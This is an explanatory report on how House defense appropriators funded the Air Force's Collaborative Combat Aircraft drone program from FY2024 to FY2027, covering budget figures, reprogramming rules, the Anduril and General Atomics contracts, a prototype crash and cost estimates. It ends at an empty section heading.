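# House Defense Appropriators and Funding for the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft

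## The drones, the subcommittee and how the money moves

Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are jet-powered drones that the US Air Force is developing to fly in combat alongside crewed fighters. The name also refers to the program that buys them. Pilots in F-22s and F-35s, and later in the F-47, a fighter still in development, would assign tasks to the drones. Software that relies partly on artificial intelligence would determine how to carry out those tasks. Congress pays for the program mainly through an annual defense spending law. The House Appropriations Subcommittee on Defense (the subcommittee) writes the first draft of the House's version.

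### What the Air Force wants the drones for

The Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, lists the missions the Air Force has in mind for the drones in *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025): fighting other aircraft, striking ground targets, electronic warfare, finding targets for others to hit, and surveillance and reconnaissance. The report describes the drones as "potentially" equipped for these missions, and the list does not imply that one aircraft would do them all. An earlier edition, from January 2025, says the drones might fly alone or in small groups.

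A pilot assigns a drone a task, and mission autonomy software, which the Air Force buys separately from the aircraft, decides how the drone performs it. How much the software should decide is still unsettled. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress weigh the risks and benefits of relying on it more heavily, since future versions may react to a changing battle faster than a human operator can.

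The case for the drones rests largely on cost. The Air Force's fleet has shrunk since the 1990s, partly because aircraft are so expensive to develop, buy and operate. Air Force officials have estimated that a CCA might cost about one-third as much as a crewed fighter. They also expect crews to do much of their CCA training virtually, so the aircraft would fly less and need less maintenance.

The estimate is vague about which fighter the one-third refers to. As a rough guide, the House Appropriations Committee proposed $4.55 billion in procurement money for 42 Air Force F-35As in fiscal year (FY) 2026, which runs from 1 October 2025 to 30 September 2026. That is about $108 million per aircraft, a third of which is about $36 million.

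The Air Force wants cheaper aircraft so that it can buy a lot of them. China has built up long-range missiles and air defenses to keep American aircraft at a distance, and a larger mixed force of drones and crewed fighters could overwhelm those defenses. In 2023 General Kenneth Wilsbach, now the Air Force's chief of staff, said in remarks quoted by the Congressional Research Service that with many more objects in the sky, an enemy has to decide which ones are worth a missile. The Air Force also plans to operate from many small, scattered bases in wartime, and drones at those bases could supply extra sensors and weapons. In a 2025 report to Congress, it described CCA as an addition to crewed fighters, not a replacement for them.

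The number most often cited for the program is 1,000 aircraft. It dates from 2023 and assumes two drones for each of about 500 advanced crewed fighters. Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, called it a "planning assumption" for staff to use in working out how to organize units, how much training space they need and how to maintain the aircraft. It was never an order, and Congress has not funded anything close to that many aircraft. The Air Force planned to order more than 100 aircraft over five years for Increment 1, the first batch, which Anduril and General Atomics are building.

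### The subcommittee and its leaders

The House Appropriations Committee divides the government's annual spending among subcommittees, and the defense subcommittee has by far the largest share. It controls roughly half of the appropriations Congress provides each year, according to Roll Call's *It's Calvert vs. Kim in redrawn Southern California district* (2025). An appropriation is a law that lets an agency spend money. The subcommittee's bill covers most of what the Defense Department does, but military construction, family housing and nuclear warheads fall under other bills.

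In *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2026* (2025), the report on its FY2026 bill, the House Appropriations Committee proposed $831.5 billion in discretionary funding for the department. Its proposal for CCA research and development came to about 0.06 percent of that.

Ken Calvert, a California Republican, chairs the subcommittee. Betty McCollum, a Minnesota Democrat, is its ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. The House Appropriations Committee's page *Defense* lists ten Republicans and seven Democrats on the panel. Roll Call's *Defense panels face big roster upheaval* (2022) reported before that year's elections that McCollum was then chair and that Calvert stood to take over if Republicans won the House, which they did.

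The House Armed Services Committee is separate from the defense appropriations subcommittee, though newcomers often confuse them. It drafts the House version of the annual National Defense Authorization Act. The United States Studies Centre's *What are the Armed Services Committees?* explains that Congress uses this law to authorize funding for the armed services and set rules for new programs. The American Institute of Physics, which covers Congress for scientific readers, notes that agencies treat the amounts in authorization bills as recommendations and that binding budget dollars come from the appropriations committees. Congress can therefore authorize the full CCA budget without giving the Air Force any money to spend.

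The two committees can support different funding levels for the same program. For FY2026, the House-passed authorization bill would have authorized the amount the Air Force requested for CCA, while the House-passed appropriations bill contained a different amount.

The November 2026 elections will change who runs the subcommittee. Democrats won at least 258 House seats, according to PBS News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026), and will take control when the new Congress convenes in January 2027. Committee chairs go to the majority party, as Daniel (2026) notes in *Midterms 2026*, so Calvert will lose the chairmanship even though he kept his seat. He beat a fellow Republican incumbent, Young Kim, in California's redrawn 40th District, as ABC News reported in *Republican Ken Calvert wins reelection to U.S. House* (2026).

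McCollum also won re-election, CBS News projected, and she is the natural successor. When Democrats last won the House from Republicans, in 2018, the subcommittee's ranking member, Peter Visclosky, was set to become its chair, according to the Arms Control Association's *Election Shuffles Congressional Leaders*. House Democrats could still choose someone else.

### One budget request, step by step

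The FY2026 request for CCA makes a good example, because it went through every stage and the two chambers disagreed about it.

The process starts with the President's budget request, which the Air Force supports with detailed justification books. Each program appears on a budget line, a separately numbered item for which Congress sets and tracks an amount. CCA was once funded through the line for Next Generation Air Dominance (NGAD), the program that produced the F-47. For FY2026, the Air Force requested $126.4 million in discretionary funding for CCA, made up of $111.4 million for research and development and $15 million for procurement.

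The subcommittee then holds hearings, questions officials and writes a draft bill. Between February and June 2025, it held six oversight hearings and seven classified sessions. It had incomplete information that year because the administration had sent only an abbreviated budget. The House Appropriations Committee complained of "the lack of a full budget proposal and detailed justification material" but wrote its bill to stay on schedule.

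Next, the full House Appropriations Committee debates the draft, amends it and votes. The committee issues a report with the bill, and for a program of CCA's size the report matters more than the bill. The bill provides a single sum for all Air Force research, which the report's tables divide among the budget lines. The report also contains instructions to the department, such as an order for quarterly briefings on CCA. The committee filed its FY2026 report on 16 June 2025 and proposed $494.9 million for CCA research and development, more than four times the discretionary request.

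The bill then goes to the House floor. The House passed the FY2026 version over McCollum's opposition. Her floor speech against it appears in the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Defense 119th Congress*. House passage settles only that chamber's position. The Senate Appropriations Committee wrote its own bill and report, and proposed the amount the Air Force had requested for CCA. Negotiators from the two chambers had to close a gap of more than $380 million in research money.

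Their agreement becomes a single text, accompanied by an explanatory statement that sets out the final amount for each line. Both chambers must pass the text and the President must sign it before any figure is enacted. Every earlier figure is either a request or the proposal of one chamber or committee. By this stage, the defense bill has often been combined with others. Rep. Ken Calvert's office, in *FY26 Defense Bill Advances President Trump and Chairman Calvert's National Security Priorities* (2026), announced the FY2026 bill's passage on 22 January 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year, as part of a package that also funded homeland security, health, education, transportation and housing.

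After enactment, the Air Force can sign contracts and spend. The Defense Department first records the approved amount for every line in a baseline, and it measures any later movement of money against it.

The FY2027 bill has gone through the early steps in the same order. Rep. Ken Calvert drafted it, according to his office's *Rep. Calvert's FY27 Defense Appropriations Bill Passed by Appropriations Committee* (2026), and the full committee approved it on 24 June 2026. Defense Daily's *House Appropriators Approve $1.07 Trillion FY '27 Defense Bill Amid Reconciliation Uncertainty* gives the vote as 34 to 27.

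### When Congress misses the deadline

Congress often has not passed a defense appropriations act by 1 October, when the fiscal year starts. It then usually passes a continuing resolution, a law that extends the previous year's funding for a set period. In late November 2025, almost two months into FY2026, the Defense Department was operating under one that ran through 30 January 2026.

A stopgap keeps existing work going but suits a growing program badly, because spending stays at about the old rate regardless of the new request. The usual terms also bar the department from starting new programs or raising production rates unless Congress writes in an exception. This partly affected CCA in FY2025. In January 2025, the fourth month of the fiscal year, the Congressional Research Service noted that Air Force officials had reportedly said concept work on Increment 2, the second batch, could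 go ahead once Congress approved that year's funding.

The eventual approval was itself a continuing resolution that lasted for the rest of the year. Because there was no ordinary defense appropriations act for FY2025, there was no ordinary explanatory statement either, so the Congressional Research Service had to take the enacted CCA figure from the Defense Department's budget documents.

### Kinds of money, and the limits on moving it

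Congress funds the design, construction and testing of prototypes from the research, development, test and evaluation account, and the purchase of production aircraft from the procurement account. For CCA, research money pays for finding out whether the drones work, while a sizable procurement line is a sign that the Air Force intends to buy them in quantity. Procurement made up only 12 percent of the $126.4 million in discretionary funding that the Air Force requested for the program for FY2026.

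Funding is also divided by the type of law that provides it. Discretionary funding comes through the annual appropriations acts, which the subcommittee handles. Mandatory funding comes through other laws. For CCA, that law was the 2025 reconciliation act, which provided $678 million for development. Reconciliation is a special procedure that lets Congress pass a budget law with only a simple majority in the Senate.

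The subcommittee did not write that law. The House Appropriations Committee stated in its FY2026 report that the administration's mandatory proposals "fall outside the jurisdiction of this Committee", although it had shaped its own bill to complement them. The Air Force nevertheless counted the $678 million in mandatory money as part of its FY2026 CCA budget, which brought the total for research and procurement to $804.4 million. The discretionary request alone was $126.4 million.

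The administration planned to use reconciliation again for part of its FY2027 defense request. After the November elections, McDougall (2026) judged in *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown* that another reconciliation bill was unlikely. If so, new CCA money would have to come through the annual bill, where the subcommittee has a say over all of it.

Once Congress has set the amounts, the Air Force has limited freedom to change them. Moving money from one purpose to another is called reprogramming. Under the rule restated in the House Appropriations Committee's FY2026 report, the department needs advance approval from the congressional defense committees to move money into or out of a research or procurement line if the amount exceeds $15 million or 20 percent of the line, whichever is less.

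The limit is $15 million for budget lines above $75 million and 20 percent for smaller ones. If Congress had enacted the House's proposed $494.9 million for CCA research, the Air Force could have moved only $15 million of it, about 3 percent, without asking. If the $15 million requested for CCA procurement had been enacted, the Air Force could have moved only $3 million of it without asking.

The department also can't avoid the limit by moving money in small pieces, because the limit applies to the running total. If the Air Force took $10 million out of a large CCA line in the spring and wanted another $6 million in the summer, it would need approval for the second move. If Congress has specifically increased or cut an item, the department must enter it in its baseline at the amount Congress stated and follow separate approval procedures to change it.

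## Requests and appropriations from fiscal 2024 to fiscal 2027

Research money paid for nearly all of the CCA program through FY2026. For FY2027, House appropriators have proposed the first large sum for buying aircraft. In the table, R stands for research and development money and P for procurement money.

| Fiscal year | Requested (discretionary) | Proposed by House committee | Proposed by Senate committee | Enacted (discretionary) | Mandatory money |
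|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $522M in all, of which $392M R inside the NGAD line | No separate CCA line | No separate CCA line | No separate CCA line | None |
| 2025 | $557.1M R | $531.4M R | Move CCA from the NGAD line to its own | $711.7M R | None |
| 2026 | $126.4M ($111.4M R, $15.0M P) | $494.9M R | $126.4M, as requested | $166.4M ($151.4M R, $15.0M P) | $678M, almost all R |
| 2027 | $2.58B R and P | $2.54B R and P, including $977M P | Draft bill released in November 2026 | Nothing for the full year as of 7 December 2026 | None requested |

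### FY2024: money inside another program's line

The Air Force's budget overview for FY2024 put the CCA request at $522 million. Of that, $392 million was in the research line for NGAD, and the other $130 million, about a quarter of the request, was elsewhere in the budget.

The requests have no matching enacted figure because Congress provided an amount for the NGAD line as a whole, which also paid for the crewed fighter.

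In June 2024, nine months into the fiscal year, the Pentagon reportedly asked to shift another $150 million to CCA, which would have added 38 percent to the $392 million. A transfer of that size needs advance approval from the congressional defense committees.

### FY2025: more than the Air Force asked for

For FY2025 the Air Force requested $557.1 million for CCA research, again inside the NGAD line. The House committee's draft cut $25.7 million, a little under 5 percent, leaving $531.4 million. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Senate committee recommended moving the CCA money out of the NGAD line and into its own line.

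Neither committee's bill became law. Congress instead funded the department through the Full-Year Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2025. CCA research received $711.7 million, which was $154.6 million (28 percent) more than requested.

The $711.7 million is surprising for a continuing resolution. No explanatory statement gives a reason for the amount, so it doesn't show that appropriators made a line-by-line decision to give CCA more than the Air Force wanted.

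### FY2026: one program, two laws

The Air Force budgeted $804.4 million for CCA in FY2026. It requested $126.4 million of that, less than 16 percent, from appropriators and counted on the 2025 reconciliation act for the other $678 million.

Unlike an annual appropriation, the reconciliation money remains available for the department to commit until 30 September 2029, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Defense Budget* (2026). The Air Force chose to treat the $678 million as FY2026 money, though the law did not require it. Congress also passed the act without the usual report or statement tying each sum to a budget line, so the department had to work out the allocation in a spending plan.

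The tables in the FY2026 joint explanatory statement, which the House and Senate Appropriations Committees agreed on, list $676.75 million in mandatory money for the CCA research line and $0.9 million for the procurement line. The total of $677.65 million rounds to the familiar $678 million.

#### Why the House figure was so much higher

Timing explains most of the gap between the House committee's $494.9 million and the $111.4 million requested for research. The committee approved its bill 36 to 27 on 12 June 2025, before the Pentagon had publicly released its request, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *House Appropriators Want More Transparency for Big-Ticket Air Force Buys*. The line-by-line request reached Congress on 26 June, and President Trump signed the reconciliation act on 4 July.

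Without a current request, the committee appears to have started from the FY2025 appropriations and the department's year-old projection of its FY2026 needs, according to the Congressional Research Service. The CCA figure is consistent with this, since it equals the $494.9 million that the Air Force had projected for FY2026 a year earlier.

The House's $494.9 million and the reconciliation act's $678 million largely cover the same year's work, so adding them counts much of it twice. The House figure came from a plan in which annual appropriations paid for the program's research, but by the time the actual request arrived, the Air Force had moved most of that cost to reconciliation. Adding the two gives about $1.17 billion, which is $368.5 million more than the Air Force's $804.4 million and looks like a 46 percent increase because of the double counting.

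The Senate's authorization bill for FY2026 would have authorized $789.4 million for CCA research, the sum of the $111.4 million request and the $678 million. Senators started from the new split, while the House committee had started from the old plan.

The $494.9 million in the House bill is poor evidence of a deliberate increase, because the committee chose the figure before it could compare it with the detailed request. Some members may nonetheless have welcomed more money for CCA. The committee had described its bill as a complement to the administration's mandatory proposals, and members had both the detailed request and the reconciliation act by the time the full House passed the bill on 18 July with the figure unchanged.

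#### What Congress enacted

The Senate committee reported its bill, which matched the request, on 31 July. Negotiators released their agreement on 20 January 2026. The House passed it two days later, but the Senate amended the package, so the House had to vote again on 3 February. The President signed the act that day.

The final amounts were $151.365 million for research and $15.048 million for procurement, or $166.4 million in all. Procurement matched the request. Research was $40 million above the request and $343.5 million below the House's proposal. The tables list the extra $40 million only as a "classified adjustment". Congress puts the details of these adjustments in a classified annex, so the public can't tell what the money is for.

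With mandatory funding included, CCA had about $844 million attributed to FY2026, $40 million more than the Air Force had planned on. The entire difference comes from the classified adjustment.

The Air Force had counted on $900 million from the reconciliation act for the F-47 fighter, but the agreement's tables show only $400 million. Appropriators added the missing $500 million to the F-47's annual funding and labeled it "reconciliation funding incongruence". CCA needed no such addition because it had received almost exactly the expected amount from reconciliation. That probably helps explain why the negotiators stayed so close to the request for CCA.

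A few related items fall outside the CCA total. Congress added $15 million for CCA propulsion to the Air Force's advanced engine line and $1 million for 3D-printed CCA wings to a manufacturing line. It also provided $64.2 million for a separate research line called Autonomous Collaborative Platforms, for which the request was $62.0 million. Published totals differ partly because a broader definition of the program could include some of these items.

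#### A rounding problem that isn't only rounding

The Congressional Research Service gives the FY2026 base request for CCA as $0.18 billion and the enacted amount as $0.17 billion. That base request is roughly $50 million more than the Air Force's own discretionary figure of $126.4 million.

Spare parts are the most likely explanation. According to a note, the table's figures include aircraft spares and repair parts, which the Air Force buys through separate lines. However, the table doesn't show how much of the CCA figure is for spares. The $0.17 billion in the enacted column also matches the $166.4 million in the two CCA lines, which leaves nothing for spares, so the two columns may not count the same things.

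Congress added $40 million to the request in the budget lines, although comparing the rounded figures would make it look like a cut of about $10 million.

### FY2027: the first large procurement request

For FY2027, the Air Force requested a total of $2.58 billion for CCA research and procurement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026). That is about three times the $844 million attributed to FY2026 and more than 15 times the discretionary part of that amount.

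All of the $2.58 billion requested for CCA in FY2027 is discretionary, so the program's budget that year doesn't depend on whether Congress passes another reconciliation act. The administration again requested reconciliation money for defense, this time $350 billion, and Calvert objected to relying on such money for priority needs.

The House committee's bill (H.R. 9495) and report (119-715), released on 26 June 2026, would provide $2.54 billion for CCA, about $40 million or 1.6 percent less than the request. CCA did fairly well compared with other programs. Across the weapon systems that the Congressional Research Service tracks, the committee proposed $3.2 billion less than the department requested.

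The committee's figure is much closer to the request than it was a year earlier, and timing is again a plausible reason. The department sent its line-by-line request on 21 April, two months before the committee approved the bill, so this time members had a current request to work from.

Breaking Defense's *House appropriators release 1 trillion defense bill for FY27* (2026) reported that procurement accounts for $977 million of the House amount. That leaves roughly $1.56 billion of the $2.54 billion total for research and any spares. Research would still take the larger share, but procurement would rise from $15 million to $977 million in one year. The FY2026 procurement line also paid for modifications to CCA, which is different from ordering a production batch.

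The House report's funding tables do not list how many drones the $977 million would buy. At $36 million each, the rough benchmark of one-third the price of an F-35A, the money would cover about 27 aircraft if all of it went to aircraft. Some will presumably go to support equipment and other costs, and the actual price per aircraft may be quite different.

The authorization bill that the House passed on 22 July would authorize $2.44 billion for CCA, $140 million below the request. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version would authorize the full $2.58 billion. Unlike the year before, House authorizers and appropriators both propose less than the request, and the authorizers would cut more.

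### Where the FY2027 bill stands

As of 7 December 2026, no full-year defense appropriations act for FY2027 had become law, and the Defense Department was operating under a continuing resolution that runs through 11 December. The House cleared the resolution on 1 September, according to *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President* (Smith, 2026).

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the text of its defense bill on 16 November, almost five months after the House committee filed its own. A notice on the text describes it as a draft "in preparation for markup", the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it.

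In the Senate draft, the committee moved nearly $69 billion that the administration had requested as mandatory money into the annual bill, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. This has little bearing on CCA because the CCA request was already in the annual bill.

Congress is now working on another stopgap. Negotiators ended the weekend of 5 and 6 December without a deal (Cohen, 2026, *BGOV Budget*). Senate leaders want a large package that would fund the government into early 2027 and include the defense authorization bill, a farm bill and other items. House Republican leaders reportedly prefer a standalone funding bill (Rosenberg, 2026, *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown*). If neither approach passes by Friday night, 11 December, parts of the government will shut down.

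Defense officials want the next stopgap spending bill to include extra money for munitions, which would not help fund CCA. Cohen reported that the Pentagon's comptroller, Jules Hurst, put the need at $45 billion.

### What a stopgap does to a program entering production

A continuing resolution would sharply limit CCA funding because the rate of spending is generally set by the previous year's annual appropriations, which were only $166.4 million for CCA. At that rate, the program would receive about $33 million for the 72 days from 1 October to 11 December, compared with about $500 million at the House committee's proposed level. These figures are rough because the Air Force doesn't spend evenly through the year.

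The reconciliation money makes the problem worse because it supplied about four-fifths of the FY2026 total but doesn't count toward the rate at which a stopgap funds the program. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* raises the general objection that continuing resolutions extend annual appropriations but not programs paid for through reconciliation. The Air Force put most of its FY2026 CCA request into the reconciliation act, which left the program with a very low base for the following year.

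Any reconciliation money that the Air Force hasn't yet committed remains available and could soften the effect. Almost a year after passage, the department had committed only about half of the act's defense money, though the share for CCA may have been higher or lower. Nearly all of CCA's $678 million is in the research line, so it can keep prototypes flying and software under development but can't replace procurement money.

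Stopgap funding acts usually bar new starts and higher production rates, which is a second obstacle. Because the FY2026 procurement line covered modifications, ordering production aircraft with FY2027 money would probably require either a full-year appropriations act or an exception in the stopgap. A delay of a few weeks might matter little, but a stopgap lasting well into 2027 could hold up production at Anduril and General Atomics, the builders of the first batch.

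A full-year continuing resolution would not necessarily freeze the program, because the outcome depends on what Congress writes into the law. Under the full-year resolution for FY2025, CCA received $711.7 million, more than the Air Force had requested.

### The five-year plan and the actual path

Each year's budget request includes a projection for the following years, which doesn't bind Congress or the Air Force but shows how fast the service expects a program to grow. The projection in the FY2025 request started at $557 million for CCA, fell to $494.9 million in FY2026 and reached $3.1 billion in FY2029.

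The plan called for $1.05 billion in research funding over the first two years. Congress provided $863 million for CCA research through annual appropriations, 18 percent less than planned. The $678 million in mandatory funding from reconciliation raised the total to $1.54 billion, 46 percent more than planned.

The $2.58 billion request for FY2027 is 83 percent of the amount the old plan had for FY2029. So far, Congress has enacted only the part of that request covered by the stopgap.

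## How Anduril and General Atomics came to build the first batch

In April 2024 the Air Force picked Anduril and General Atomics from five companies to build test aircraft, and in June 2026 it gave both companies production contracts. It has explained little about how it judged the bids, and it has classified the price per aircraft.

### From five companies to two

In early 2024, the Air Force awarded the first contracts to design a CCA to five companies. Three of them, Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, had long built combat aircraft. The other two were General Atomics, best known for the Predator and Reaper drones, and Anduril, a young defense technology company from California that had acquired its aircraft design only the year before.

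That April the Air Force announced that it would keep funding only Anduril and General Atomics. According to the Air Force's *Air Force exercises two Collaborative Combat Aircraft option awards*, the money covered detailed design, manufacture and testing of "production representative" aircraft, which are test aircraft built much like the eventual production models.

The other three companies stayed in a pool of more than 20 firms eligible for later work, and the Air Force said that any of them could still compete to produce Increment 1. They would have to do so with their own money, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force wants almost $1B to buy first CCA drones in 2027* (2026). Anduril and General Atomics had government funding to build and fly their aircraft before the production decision, which gave them an advantage.

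The Air Force invited all five companies to bid again in the production round and chose the same two. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the purchase of fighters and advanced aircraft, told reporters that the service had considered whether bidders could meet its schedule, cost criteria and performance requirements, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. The Air Force also called the winning aircraft the most capable and cost-effective options. It did not announce how much weight each criterion carried, how the bids scored or what the losing companies would have charged, so outsiders can't tell whether cost, schedule or performance decided the choice. The 2024 announcement gave no reasons for preferring these two designs.

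### Where the two designs came from

Anduril's YFQ-44A began as Fury, a drone from Blue Force Technologies, a small company that Anduril bought in 2023. Blue Force had meant Fury to play the enemy in air combat training, so it needed to fly like a fighter. The 2023 design was about 20 feet long, roughly half the dimensions of an F-16, with one small turbofan engine and a top speed just below the speed of sound. The YFQ-44A carries its weapons outside the body.

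Anduril mainly emphasizes ease of manufacture. The company says it gave up some technical sophistication for a simple design, proven components and factory lines that use common machinery. According to The Aviationist (2026), the aircraft is largely meant to release weapons using targeting data from crewed aircraft, though it also has its own infrared sensor.

General Atomics based the YFQ-42A on the XQ-67A, an experimental drone it had built for the Air Force Research Laboratory. Company officials have said the XQ-67A was built more for endurance than for speed and maneuverability.

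The YFQ-42A keeps the general shape, with slender wings, a V-shaped tail and an air intake on its back, but General Atomics modified it to fly faster and turn harder. It has an internal weapons bay. The company calls its approach "genus/species," meaning that it can adapt one common core aircraft for different missions and customers.

Despite their different origins, the two aircraft would do much the same job at first. Each is planned to carry two AIM-120s, the standard American medium-range air-to-air missile.

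### Flight tests, exercises and a crash

The YFQ-42A first flew on 27 August 2025 and the YFQ-44A on 31 October. In the designations, "Y" stands for a prototype, "F" for fighter and "Q" for an uncrewed aircraft.

Weapons work started with integration. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the Air Force's fighter units, reported on that step in February 2026. In July a YFQ-44A fired a live AIM-120 for the first time. The Air Force stressed afterward that CCA will not use weapons autonomously and that a human operator makes every decision to release one.

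The Air Force has also set up an Experimental Operations Unit to work out how ordinary squadrons would use the drones. In April 2026 its airmen, rather than engineers or test pilots, flew several YFQ-44A sorties from Edwards Air Force Base in California. They were refining procedures for deploying and maintaining a CCA within reach of an enemy. Both aircraft joined an exercise at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada from 21 July, their first rehearsal of operating from scattered bases.

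On 23 April the Netherlands became the first ally to commit funding to Increment 1, Military Times (2026) reported. The Dutch money will pay for two more drones, which will remain American property and fly with the unit at Nellis Air Force Base, also in Nevada.

The one serious interruption came on 6 April 2026, when a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after takeoff from a company-owned airport in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics and the Air Force investigated together and traced the crash to an autopilot that had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and center of gravity, according to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026). The company's president, David Alexander, blamed a new high-performance autopilot developed for this prototype, as reported in Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42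 Mishap*.

According to Defense One (2026), General Atomics changed the software, flights resumed on 20 May, and the company announced the resumption the next day. Ground testing continued during the pause, which lasted a little over six weeks.

The autopilot handles only basic flying, under the direction of the separate mission autonomy software. The crash is therefore weak evidence about whether the program's AI works, but it shows that a drone can fail at basic flying, the more familiar part of the job, for which General Atomics itself was responsible.

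### The June 2026 production contracts

On 17 June 2026 the Air Force awarded both companies contracts for final engineering development and production, and made separate awards for mission autonomy software. The aircraft's designations then lost the "Y" and became FQ-42A and FQ-44A. Helfrich said that the companies' contracts were new, not extensions of the 2024 ones, and that the April crash had not affected the decision to choose two firms.

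The Air Force disclosed only some of the terms:

- **Quantity:** more than 150 aircraft from the two companies combined by the end of the decade, up from the earlier plan for more than 100.
- **Coverage:** the first three production lots, with further Increment 1 contracts to follow.
- **Split:** undisclosed. Orders will depend partly on how well each company delivers "capability at speed and scale", in Helfrich's words.
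- **Value:** the announcement gave no dollar amounts.

It is not clear whether the first three lots contain all 150 aircraft or some would come under the later contracts. The delivery schedule is also unclear. In the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink spoke of plans to "procure" the aircraft by the end of the decade, which could mean ordering them by then but receiving some later.

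The awards came four months ahead of schedule, which Helfrich took as a sign that both designs were mature enough for full-scale manufacturing. The Air Force made the awards less than eight months after the YFQ-44A's first flight and about a month before it fired a live missile, so it accepted some risk that later tests would find faults in aircraft already on the production line.

Large orders under these contracts still depend on the FY2027 appropriation.

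### What the factories can build

Anduril builds the FQ-44A at Arsenal-1, a new factory near Columbus, Ohio. The company announced the factory in January 2025, said in March 2026 that production had started there, and rolled out the first Ohio-built aircraft in late July.

Anduril says the line can deliver up to 150 aircraft a year as currently configured. Manufacturing Business Technology's *Pentagon Awards Production Contracts for New Unmanned Aircraft* quotes Anduril as saying that everything on the line is on wheels so that the company can rearrange or expand production.

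That is far more than the Air Force plans to buy in the next few years. If the two companies delivered 150 aircraft evenly from 2027 through 2030, they would together build about 38 a year, a quarter of what Anduril says it could make alone. Anduril's stated capacity is still unproven, since building a factory's first aircraft shows very little about how fast it can build the hundredth. But if the figure is even roughly right, funding will limit the fleet's size before Anduril's factory space does.

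General Atomics has given less detail. It said in June that manufacturing was "already well underway" and in July that full-scale manufacturing had begun, but did not say whether a production aircraft had left the factory. It had already built several YFQ-42As in low-rate production.

In October, General Atomics brought in Spirit Defense, a Boeing subsidiary, to help raise FQ-42 output and meet Air Force demand over the next six years, according to Trevithick (2026) in *General Atomics FQ-42 CCA Drone Production Ramp Up To Be Boosted*. Boeing lost its own bid to build Increment 1, but it now has a share of the work through Spirit.

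### Does a drone cost one-third as much as a fighter?

Kendall, the former Air Force secretary, had the F-35 in mind when he set the one-third goal, which he put at around $30 million or less per CCA. Helfrich said in March 2026 that the Air Force was "doing much better than that". In June he said more cautiously that it was meeting or exceeding the goal, at less than roughly $30 million per aircraft. The exact cost is classified.

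The usual check is to divide the procurement money by the number of aircraft. For the T-7A, a new jet trainer, the Department of Defense's *FY2027 Weapons* (2026) lists $733.3 million in requested procurement money for 23 aircraft:

$733.3 million ÷ 23 = $31.9 million each

That average includes modifications, spares and support equipment, so it is higher than the price of the aircraft alone. On the CCA page, the department requested $1,147.9 million for procurement but left the quantity blank, so nobody can calculate an official average from it.

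The procurement request does break down further. It includes $996.5 million for CCA procurement in FY2027 and $150 million in advance procurement to support purchases in FY2028, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants Nearly $1 Billion to Start Buying CCAs in 2027*. The advance money doesn't belong in a price for the FY2027 aircraft. With the $996.5 million alone, it is possible to run the sum backward from an assumed price:

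| Assumed cost per aircraft | Calculation | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| $25M | $996.5M ÷ $25M | 39 |
| $30M | $996.5M ÷ $30M | 33 |
| $36M, a third of the F-35A benchmark used earlier | $996.5M ÷ $36M | 27 |

Travis Sharp of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank, estimated about 30 aircraft. He rounded down because early production aircraft usually cost more than later ones. Air & Space Forces Magazine suggested around 40 if the price fell below $25 million, but noted that initial spares would complicate the calculation.

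None of these figures can be used to check the Air Force's claim, because each is a quantity calculated from a price. Dividing the money by 30 or 40 aircraft would give roughly the same price.

The claim depends more on what the $30 million includes than on which fighter is used for comparison. At $30 million, a CCA would cost 28 percent of the $108 million that the House committee's FY2026 figures imply for an F-35A, so the claim would hold on that comparison. But the Air Force buys mission autonomy software separately and hasn't said whether its figure covers spares or ground equipment, so a combat-ready drone could cost noticeably more than the airframe.

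From FY2024 to April 2026, the Air Force also spent almost $1.91 billion on development. That comes to about $12.7 million per aircraft if it buys 150, or $1.9 million if it eventually buys 1,000, so the savings depend on buying in quantity. This doesn't refute the one-third claim, because comparisons of purchase price normally leave out development for crewed fighters too.

### One manufacturer or two

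The Air Force's main argument for keeping both companies is competition. Neither knows how many aircraft it will build in later lots, and a company that falls behind or raises its price risks losing orders to the other. The service says it expects continuous competition to bring costs down over time.

Having two companies also reduces the risk of delay. While the YFQ-42A was grounded, the exercise with the YFQ-44A went ahead. Helfrich credited a "resilient, multi-vendor approach" for the lack of delay, as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash*. He runs the program and has reason to present the crash in a good light, but his point is sound, because with a single design the same fault would have stopped all CCA flying for six weeks.

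The case against splitting the order starts with the learning curve that Sharp described. Workers and suppliers get more efficient as they build more of the same aircraft, and splitting an order slows this down. Suppose, for illustration, that unit cost falls by 10 percent each time a company doubles its total output. If two companies each build 75 aircraft, the last one from each costs about 11 percent more than the 150th from a single company would (1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.11). Competition would have to save at least that much to break even on price.

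Buying two designs also means stocking two sets of spare parts, running two maintenance courses and testing every software update on both aircraft. A shared government software standard should make it easier to move mission software between them, but it doesn't make their engines or landing gear interchangeable. If Anduril can build 150 aircraft a year, the Air Force doesn't need General Atomics for extra production capacity.

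For an order of around 150 aircraft, insurance is probably a better reason than competition to keep both manufacturers. The Air Force has not published prices that would show whether competition already saves enough to cover the cost of duplication. The case for two manufacturers would be stronger if the fleet grew toward 1,000, because each company would then have enough work to become efficient.

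### What Increment 2 changes

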